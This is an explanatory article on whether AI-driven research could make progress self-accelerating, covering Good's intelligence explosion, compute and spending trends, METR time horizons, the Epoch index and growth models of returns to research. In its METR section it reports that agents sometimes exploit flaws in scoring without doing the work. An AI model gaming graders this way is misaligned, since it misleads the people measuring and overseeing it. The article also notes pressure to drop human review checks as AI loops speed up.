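# Exponential, asymmetric and autonomous growth of AI as a driver of technological change

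## What the claim says and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change technology faster and less predictably than earlier inventions did, according to a claim with three parts. "Exponential" means that AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, so progress leads to further progress. "Asymmetric" means that a system can beat every expert at one task and fail at another that people find no harder, which makes its next capability hard to predict. "Autonomous" means that AI systems increasingly pursue goals without step-by-step direction from a person.

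The feedback matters mostly because it gives everyone else less time to react. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that the length of task AI models can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. Going from 12-hour tasks to 96-hour tasks takes three doublings, so a government or an employer would have 21 months to prepare at the older pace and about 12 at the newer one.

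A year might be enough if people knew what to prepare for, but AI's uneven progress makes that hard to know. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (March 2026) called it unclear which tasks language models would master that year, apart from coding and operating computers through typed commands. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, points out that AI does best where a machine can check the answers, as in chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming, because developers can then generate practically unlimited training material. Whether answers can be checked this way is therefore a rough guide to which abilities will come early, but a much poorer guide to the rest.

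Autonomy removes the human step that would otherwise slow the loop. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the company's code, and an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes too. People there still direct the work, but every check that slows the loop is also a chance for somebody to notice a mistake, and the pressure to drop such checks grows as the rest of the work speeds up.

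### Good's machine and Suleyman's wave

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this proviso, though Gizmodo mentions it. Good was in favour of building such a machine, and opened the paper by stating that human survival depended on building one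 early.

The definition alone supports little more than the conclusion that one better machine could be built. An explosion also requires a premise about how much each gain in intelligence adds to the ability to produce the next. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the history of the terms used in this argument. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. By then Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had given the process its usual name, recursive self-improvement. Most of the later dispute is about whether the premise is true.

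Good's machine is also better than people at everything at once, so his argument doesn't cover uneven abilities. Present systems are uneven. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose.

A more recent precursor is *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The book is about whether societies can contain AI and synthetic biology, and a review from NDU Press (2025) lists four features that Suleyman thinks make containment hard. Hyper-evolution is development so fast that laws and institutions fall behind. Omni-use means that one technology serves many purposes, so a system for finding medicines can also find poisons. Autonomy is operation without human control. Suleyman uses asymmetry to mean large effects from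 small inputs. The book's example is the forty-kilometre armoured column that Russia sent towards Kyiv early in its invasion of Ukraine, which small teams with hobbyist drones and improvised explosives helped to stop.

"Asymmetric" can mean that progress is uneven across tasks or that small inputs have large effects. Both senses need examining, because evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A technology could improve evenly across tasks and still let five people delay an army, or improve unevenly and have effects no larger than the effort people put in.

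The two kinds of unpredictability also differ. Rowe (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, reprints a passage in which Suleyman observes that Turing and Gordon Moore, a pioneer of the microchip, could never have predicted social media or cyberattacks. Suleyman's examples concern uncertainty about what people will do with a capability, while unevenness adds uncertainty about which capability will arrive.

### Compute, agents and kinds of growth

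Compute is the quantity of computation that developers use to train AI models, run experiments or run finished models. Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI performance, or AI labour, a given quantity of compute yields. For training there is a precise version, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use: efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves the compute needed, efficiency has doubled. On one simple measure, the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. (GPT-2 is a small model by present standards, and a fuller measure would have to allow for gains that depend on scale.)

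Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Tom Brown of Anthropic, whom Willison (2026) quotes, explains it with what the company calls compute multipliers. With a multiplier of four, a developer can train the same model with 25 units of compute instead of 100, or use all 100 units to train a better model that would previously have required 400. Multipliers stack, so a second method that doubles efficiency would bring those 100 physical units to 800 effective ones, if the two methods combine fully.

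The distinction matters for the loop because AI might speed up the research that improves efficiency without anybody building a factory, while adding more chips requires factories, electricity and money. Brown, whose company was preparing to sell its shares to the public at the time of the forecast, expects Claude to discover multipliers entirely by itself one day.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code, to reach a goal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a loop in which the system observes something, such as a file or a program's output, chooses an action, checks the result and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A language model that answers once and stops is not an agent, but it becomes one when it runs in such a loop with tools and a memory.

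An open-ended goal names an outcome but gives neither the steps nor a fixed test of completion. Goals for agents vary in how open-ended they are, which Anthropic illustrates with the requests its own staff receive as they gain experience. A junior engineer is asked to fix a broken export button, and everyone can see whether the button then works. A more experienced colleague is asked to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, without being given a method. Senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

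The extreme version of the claim comes from Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's institute. He told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 a person will more likely than not be able to tell an AI system to "make a better version of yourself" and have it do so completely autonomously.

In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the legal scholar and computer scientist Jonathan Zittrain asks by what standard an AI's successor would be "better". Perhaps each AI would also refine the definition of "better" for its successor. Descendants a few generations on might then differ greatly from the original, and Zittrain takes this as a sign of how hard such a process would be to start. Chen and colleagues organize their survey of 1,250 papers around the same question. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against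 a fixed external test, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the test. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind, usually with an automatic score and a person who audits the results. The survey doesn't cover companies' unpublished work, so it may miss the most advanced research.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, and growth is super-exponential when that rate rises. The invented numbers below show three quantities that start at 100 and grow by 50% in the first year.

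| Year | Slowing: the rate falls by 10 points a year | Exponential: 50% every year | Super-exponential: the rate rises by 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 210 | 225 | 240 |
| 3 | 273 | 338 | 408 |
| 4 | 328 | 506 | 734 |
| 5 | 360 | 759 | 1,395 |

After two years the exponential and super-exponential columns differ by about 7%, which could easily go undetected with a rough measure of AI capability. By the fifth year the super-exponential value is nearly double the exponential one, but it is still finite, as is every other value in its column. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. A single change of pace, such as a doubling time that drops from seven months to four and stays there, gives a steeper exponential, because growth is super-exponential only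 if the doubling time keeps falling.

### Assistance, automation and self-sustaining acceleration

People use "recursive self-improvement" for very different situations. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI development, while others require super-exponential growth or full autonomy. AI assisting researchers, AI doing all the research, and acceleration that sustains itself are separate things, and none of them implies the next.

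Technologies have long assisted in producing more of themselves. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls this "weak recursion" in *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay from November 2026. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Ball reserves "strong recursion" for a technology that plans and builds its own successor, which has never happened as far as anyone knows. A technology can assist a great deal in its own development without strong recursion. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Ball responded by asking who specifies the tasks, and suspects that it is very often human researchers working from objectives that human managers set.

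Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for AI taking over all research at the point where it can, on its own and at equal cost, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. A company might still employ people after that point. I. J. Good thought that AI taking over research would lead to an intelligence explosion, but it need not, because each improvement can be harder to find than the one before.

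If AI systems doing AI research on a fixed stock of chips take 12 months to double their own efficiency, they then get through twice as much work per month. The next doubling takes 18 months if it needs three times as much work as the first, but nine months if it needs only one and a half times as much. Progress can therefore slow down or speed up even with no human involved, depending on how quickly the problems get harder, which is the central question in the mathematics of the loop. Naam holds roughly the slowing view. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point but doubts that it would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

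Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A laboratory with a constant staff of 500 would meet this definition if better models made the staff productive enough that each advance came sooner than the last. Acceleration could therefore in principle come before full automation, so the popular picture of a ladder from assistance up to an explosion is misleading.

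Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also criticizes the phrase, by asking what the "self" is. Models do not buy chips or decide what a company should research. The "self" that improves therefore looks more like a company than a machine. The company is made up of people, data and capital, and it uses its own product.

Salvaggio's technical argument is about the signals used to judge whether a system has improved. Something has to generate each signal, and something has to change it when it stops being useful. Much recent progress in code and mathematics came from training against answers that a program can check. That progress does not show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Many copies of one model also share the same training, so they bring little variety to the search for ideas. Salvaggio compares such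 a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

The reply is that a feedback loop can be measured even when people are part of it, just as we can work out how much iron goes into making iron without identifying the "self" of the iron industry. METR sets the disputed term aside and asks how strong the feedback is, meaning how much faster the next improvement comes when models become more capable. That question can be answered whether the company employs ten researchers or ten thousand, provided the measurement accounts for changes in the number of researchers and the supply of chips.

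The reply answers the complaint about the word "self", but it answers the rest of the objection less well. AI companies have been adding compute very quickly, and Ball points out that this includes the compute for running models, which does much of the everyday work of research. Some of what looks like feedback may therefore be the result of capital spending. The reply also doesn't resolve the worry about checkable tasks, which Cunningham and colleagues include in their models by separating "narrow" capabilities from "broad" ones. AI could rapidly get better at the optimisation problems its developers test it on without improving as fast at the rest of research, or at work in the wider economy.

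## Measured trends in AI inputs and capabilities

Distinguishing feedback from capital spending requires knowing how fast companies are buying chips. Epoch AI, a research group with public databases on the AI industry, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 the rate was about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

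These figures understate how many more agents the chips can run. For each piece of text a language model writes, the hardware must fetch the model's parameters from memory and pass results between chips. Epoch AI therefore built an index that counts memory and communication as well as arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain compute grew 2.6-fold.

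The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the world total has grown. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. Because newer chips do more work per watt, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute is also growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Companies can't outgrow the world total indefinitely. If a company with a tenth of the world's AI compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would own all of it in about five years, and could then grow only as fast as chip production.

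### What could bend the curves

Chips are already scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to process them. A company short of chips has to divide them between paying customers and its own research, and only the research contributes directly to the feedback loop in AI development.

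The need for electricity has so far slowed the growth of AI computing less than its scale might suggest. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the largest AI supercomputers of early 2025 each used as much power as a medium-sized city. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so builders have kept finding power for bigger sites.

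Money may become the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled in the three years after GPT-4's release. In June 2026, Epoch projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would need to borrow, issue shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace, and investors can change their minds much faster than companies can build power stations or chip factories.

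### How METR computes a time horizon

AI capabilities are hard to track over long periods because they have no natural unit and models soon outgrow most tests. METR gets around this by measuring a task's length by the time skilled humans take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the resulting measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

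*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first measures how long people take to do the tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

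An agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. People review suspicious passes, because agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. The curve gives the probability of success, p, for a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

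Here h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so p is one half.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points fix k at about 0.81. On the resulting curve, GPT-5 would succeed on 66% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 26% at eight-hour tasks, and its success rate would drop to 20% at about twelve and a half hours.

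The 20% figure needed no further data, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers has to be symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. METR (2026) points out that this symmetry can lower a model's 80% horizon when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not the time an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. It also assumes a person who is new to the project. An engineer who already knows the code would often need less time.

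### From seven months to four

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the pace may have risen to a doubling every four months in 2024. In January 2026 METR revised its test suite, dropping some flawed tasks and adding longer ones. METR (2026) reports that the trend since 2019 was unchanged with the new suite, at 196 days per doubling. However, the recent part of the series became steeper. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* interprets the revision as showing growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

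By late 2025, METR's estimates of time horizons were becoming less precise. For most of the series, the true value could plausibly have been half or double the estimate. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top of the range is about eleven times the bottom. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

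The intervals widen because METR's suite has few long tasks. To compute an interval, METR draws a new set of tasks at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, fits the curve again and records the horizon. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. If a model passes about half of the two-hour tasks, and the suite has many tasks around that length, every draw gives a similar horizon. If a model passes nearly everything up to eight hours, its 50% point falls among the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the revised suite take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. When the long tasks in a draw are mostly ones the model solved, the horizon rises sharply, and when they are mostly ones it failed, the horizon falls. The upper end of the interval stretches furthest because the suite has no tasks long enough to limit it.

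The wide interval for Mythos Preview still understates the uncertainty, because resampling the same tasks can't show how the model would do on longer tasks that the suite lacks. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours from this suite is unreliable. Its intervals for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview also overlap between 8.5 and about 20 hours, which makes the size of the jump between them very uncertain. The overlap doesn't mean the two models are equal, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so METR can compare two models more precisely than it can measure either one.

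Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses different evidence to try to get past the ceiling. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, and the post suggests that the model's horizon was probably above 40 hours. But three tasks are very few, and the post expresses little confidence in any extrapolation from them.

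METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026 and evaluated public models for abilities that bear on AI research. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The same models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

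### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's series covers mainly software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader because it combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model by finding the values that together best fit all the known results. Epoch can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that a chain of shared benchmarks links them.

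In the two years to late 2025, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. Epoch AI dates this acceleration to April 2024 and finds a smaller one, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024. In December 2025, Epoch's dashboard, *Machine Learning Trends*, listed ECI growth since the start of 2024 as 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18.

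The dispute over 2026 is about whether the pace of progress rose again or one model jumped ahead. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and the same rate of progress before and after it. He rejects that reading because of models Anthropic hasn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled also includes those models and comes from the company's internal version of the index.

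A company can achieve a one-time jump in capability by training a much larger model, but this takes a great deal of compute and does not necessarily make the next jump easier. If better models were speeding up AI research, one would expect a lasting rise in the rate of progress, though other things could also cause such a rise.

It can take more than a year to distinguish a one-off jump in capabilities from a faster rate of improvement. If the old rate was 15 points a year, a model released a year after a one-off jump of 10 points would be 25 points above the starting level. If the rate had doubled instead, the model would be 30 points above it. That five-point gap is smaller than Epoch's interval for a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is about seven points wide. At 18 months the gap would be more than 12 points and should be clear.

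A rough check of public scores suggests no large change in the rate of improvement so far. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 in mid-September 2026. This is a gain of 14 to 15 points a year, close to the old rate, whereas a doubled rate would have brought the best public score to about 180. The comparison uses two models and assumes that Epoch's scale did not change, so it can't rule out a modest acceleration. It also omits the unreleased models that thezvi relies on.

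A deeper problem with the ECI is that its points have no fixed size. A higher score is good evidence that a model is more capable, but nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 is as big a gain as going from 120 to 130. If the top of the scale were stretched, steady progress would look like acceleration. Time horizons have a real unit, but moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be harder or easier than moving from 100 hours to 200.

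A single score also hides uneven abilities. In the September results, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

### From the curves to their cause

None of these curves shows that AI caused the growth. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and this growth began long before any model could help build another. At that rate, compute grows about 2.3-fold in the seven months it takes the time horizon to double. People could have produced the same exponential growth by doing all the research themselves with more chips every year.

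The faster growth since 2024 also has a competing explanation. Epoch notes that it roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at problems. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers can multiply their spending on reinforcement learning many times over only while it is a small part of the training budget. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

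The companies that train the best models have grown their own compute about fourfold a year, much faster than the world's chip sales have grown. Something other than compute may have helped capabilities keep growing at the same pace since 2023, but the slowdown in chip sales over that period doesn't show this. Crediting AI with the remaining growth would require subtracting what compute and researchers contributed, which neither the time horizon nor the ECI measures.

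It is also unclear whether growth is exponential or super-exponential. When METR compared curves in March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also saw no sign of a slowdown. But exponential and super-exponential growth look similar at first, and METR's estimates for individual models are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

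By one argument, growth in task horizons must eventually become super-exponential. A system that could do everything people can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential cannot reach infinity in a finite time. METR's author thinks the argument is good but finds little data on how sharply growth would depart from an exponential. In one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumption about this departure moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

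Some of the recent acceleration may be an artefact. Errors in the human completion times matter little for the long-run trend, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. But Tom Cunningham, also of METR, has pointed out that the times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates. If METR overestimated them by a factor of two, it would record three doublings in a year when the horizon really doubled twice, and a six-month doubling time would look like four months. If it underestimated them, the horizon has grown faster than METR has reported.

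The most practically important disagreement is about how closely METR's tasks resemble real work. A program must be able to grade the tasks, so they have clear instructions and a definite end. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other differences that METR acknowledges: the tasks involve no other agents, rarely limit resources and seldom penalize mistakes. He also considers the people METR timed to be a small and biased sample, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* is less critical of the method but agrees that it provides little evidence about when AI could do most jobs.

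METR's own results support part of the criticism. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. Time horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The measure can fail even for software. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should reflect the hours it takes, didn't predict whether a model would succeed at it.

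METR responds that the growth rate matters more than the current level of ability, since it found similar exponential trends in other fields. If that holds, AI would reach the same level in its weaker areas, but later. The 40- to 100-fold gap between computer use and software equals five to seven doublings, so computer use would trail software by three to four years if ability doubles every seven months, and by about two years if it doubles every four.

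The defence assumes a constant gap between performance on METR's tasks and on messy work, but the gap may widen because developers can train models on tasks that a program can mark. A horizon that doubled every four months on METR's suite would then predict performance on messy work less well each year. High reliability is also hard to measure. Some jobs are worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at every length, more than its whole revised suite contains.

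## When self-reinforcing progress speeds up or fades

Trend lines show how fast AI is improving, but not whether the improvement could sustain itself. To study this, researchers have borrowed a model that economists use to explain long-run technological progress. The model needs only school algebra, and in its simplest form, whether progress speeds up or fades depends on one ratio.

### More researchers, harder ideas

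A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate is proportional to its size. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of an animal population in which births exceed deaths by a constant fraction of the animals alive.

When AI systems do the research themselves, the percentage growth rate of their efficiency may not stay constant. Ord recounts a 1985 argument by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff for why it might rise. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three. All the intervals add up to four years, at which point the model gives an infinite speed.

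Solomonoff's toy model doesn't account for research getting harder. It gets harder because each discovery can be made only once, and people tend to find the easy ones first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from the web pages they train on, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have also needed substantially more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate.

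A growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 has room for both forces. For AI, its central equation is:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ / A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the staff raises the pace by only 41%, because people duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same staff achieves.

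If the number of researchers, L, stays constant, the growth rate must fall as technology, A, grows. Jones argues that technology has kept growing anyway because it allowed the population to grow, and a larger population contains more researchers.

AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips, C, is fixed. Chips that can run 1,000 AI researchers today can run 2,000 once efficiency has doubled, so labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, or L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

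growth rate of A = c × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Since c and C are constant, whether growth speeds up or fades depends only on the exponent λ − β. As efficiency rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. If the two are equal, the exponent on A is zero, so A drops out and growth is exponential.

Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call it the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The dividing line is at r = 1 because, under full automation, every doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. If a doubling of effort produces more than one doubling of efficiency, the loop gets back more labour than it needs for the next round, and progress accelerates. If it produces less than one, every round costs more than the last one paid for. (Some writers use the letter differently.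 Ord's r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also has its dividing line at 1 but takes different values elsewhere.)

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson based their 2025 analysis of a software intelligence explosion on this ratio. In such an explosion, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration without new chips or human researchers. According to Tadepalli, they assume that AI research is already fully automated and derive the conditions under which progress would then accelerate.

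### What different values of r would mean

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and parallel research wastes no effort, so that λ = 1. Each further doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but with twice the workforce, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2.

With each doubling, the workforce also doubles, but the work needed for the next one depends on r. With r = 2, the work rises by a factor of 1.41, so each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. With r = 1, the work doubles, so every doubling takes 12 months. With r = 0.5, the work quadruples, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

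| Efficiency compared with the start | Months needed if r = 0.5 | Months needed if r = 1 | Months needed if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 36 | 24 | 20 |
| 8 times | 84 | 36 | 26 |
| 16 times | 180 | 48 | 31 |
| 32 times | 372 | 60 | 34 |
| 1,024 times | 12,276 | 120 | 40 |

The times in the last column approach a limit because a series whose terms shrink by a constant factor has a finite sum. Here the sum is 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, by which time the model has gone through infinitely many doublings.

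"Fading" is a slightly misleading word for the r = 0.5 column, because efficiency still rises by the same absolute amount every year, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, and only the percentage falls. A thousandfold gain takes more than a thousand years, but a company would quadruple its efficiency in three years without buying any chips, which would matter a great deal to its competitors.

The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how sharply. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling now takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the total time converges to about 75 months instead of 41. An explosion can therefore take nearly twice as long when researchers get in each other's way, even if r is unchanged.

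### Why the curve never reaches infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation could describe part of the path well and then stop applying. Even if it fits for only a few years, it could cover an enormous range of abilities, as the r = 2 column does between its 12th and 40th months.

One reason self-reinforcing progress may break down is that efficiency has a limit. Even the best possible algorithm needs some computation, and even the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Chan and colleagues conclude that r must eventually drop below 1, though nobody knows how much progress is possible first. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly expect friction to bend such growth into an S-shaped curve well before it reaches infinity, but they say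 it is unknown at what point the friction would begin.

The time each improvement takes also limits progress. In the r = 2 example, the 20th doubling would take about half a day. Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds, in which somebody has an idea, tests it, builds it into a system and puts the new system to work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that efficiency can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every round takes at least a day, a year contains at most 366 of them, and a finite number of finite gains, however large, adds up to something finite.

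Generation times vary widely depending on what is being improved. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips would take decades, while finding a better way to train a model takes months and changing the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would probably stop producing gains soon if nothing else improved.

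If the generation time falls to some minimum and each round still multiplies efficiency by a constant factor, growth becomes exponential again. Ord therefore thinks a plausible path has four phases: steady growth at the speed of human research, acceleration as AI takes over, steady growth at the much higher speed of machine research, and finally a plateau. Only the second phase is super-exponential. On this view, monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be good evidence that growth is accelerating, but not that the curve is about to go vertical.

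A measure can also reach infinity just because of how it is defined. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If an AI system's success rate on some set of tasks reached 100%, that average would become infinite without anything else remarkable happening. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is somewhat like such a measure.

Economists have tested these equations on industries that grow by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues warn that the equations may not hold at the far higher growth rates of an intelligence explosion, partly because researchers, however many there are, have to solve some problems in sequence.

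### Capability and efficiency

Today's AI systems do only part of the research, so r alone can't describe the present. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r, the return to research, by the percentage by which total research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. With full automation that second number is 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the labour. If AI helps with only some of the work and 1% more efficiency adds only 0.4% to research effort, an r of 2 gives a product of 0.8, which is below 1, so the loop fades. As AI takes on more of the work, the second number should rise, so the product could exceed 1 without any change in r.

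Tadepalli's more basic objection is that the model adds all research labour into one total. Under this assumption, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and enough copies of a mediocre AI model would do better than a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks instead.

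In Tadepalli's model, people can do every task and AI can do some of them. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips are fixed, and the company puts both where they add most. AI progress consists of gains in capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough.

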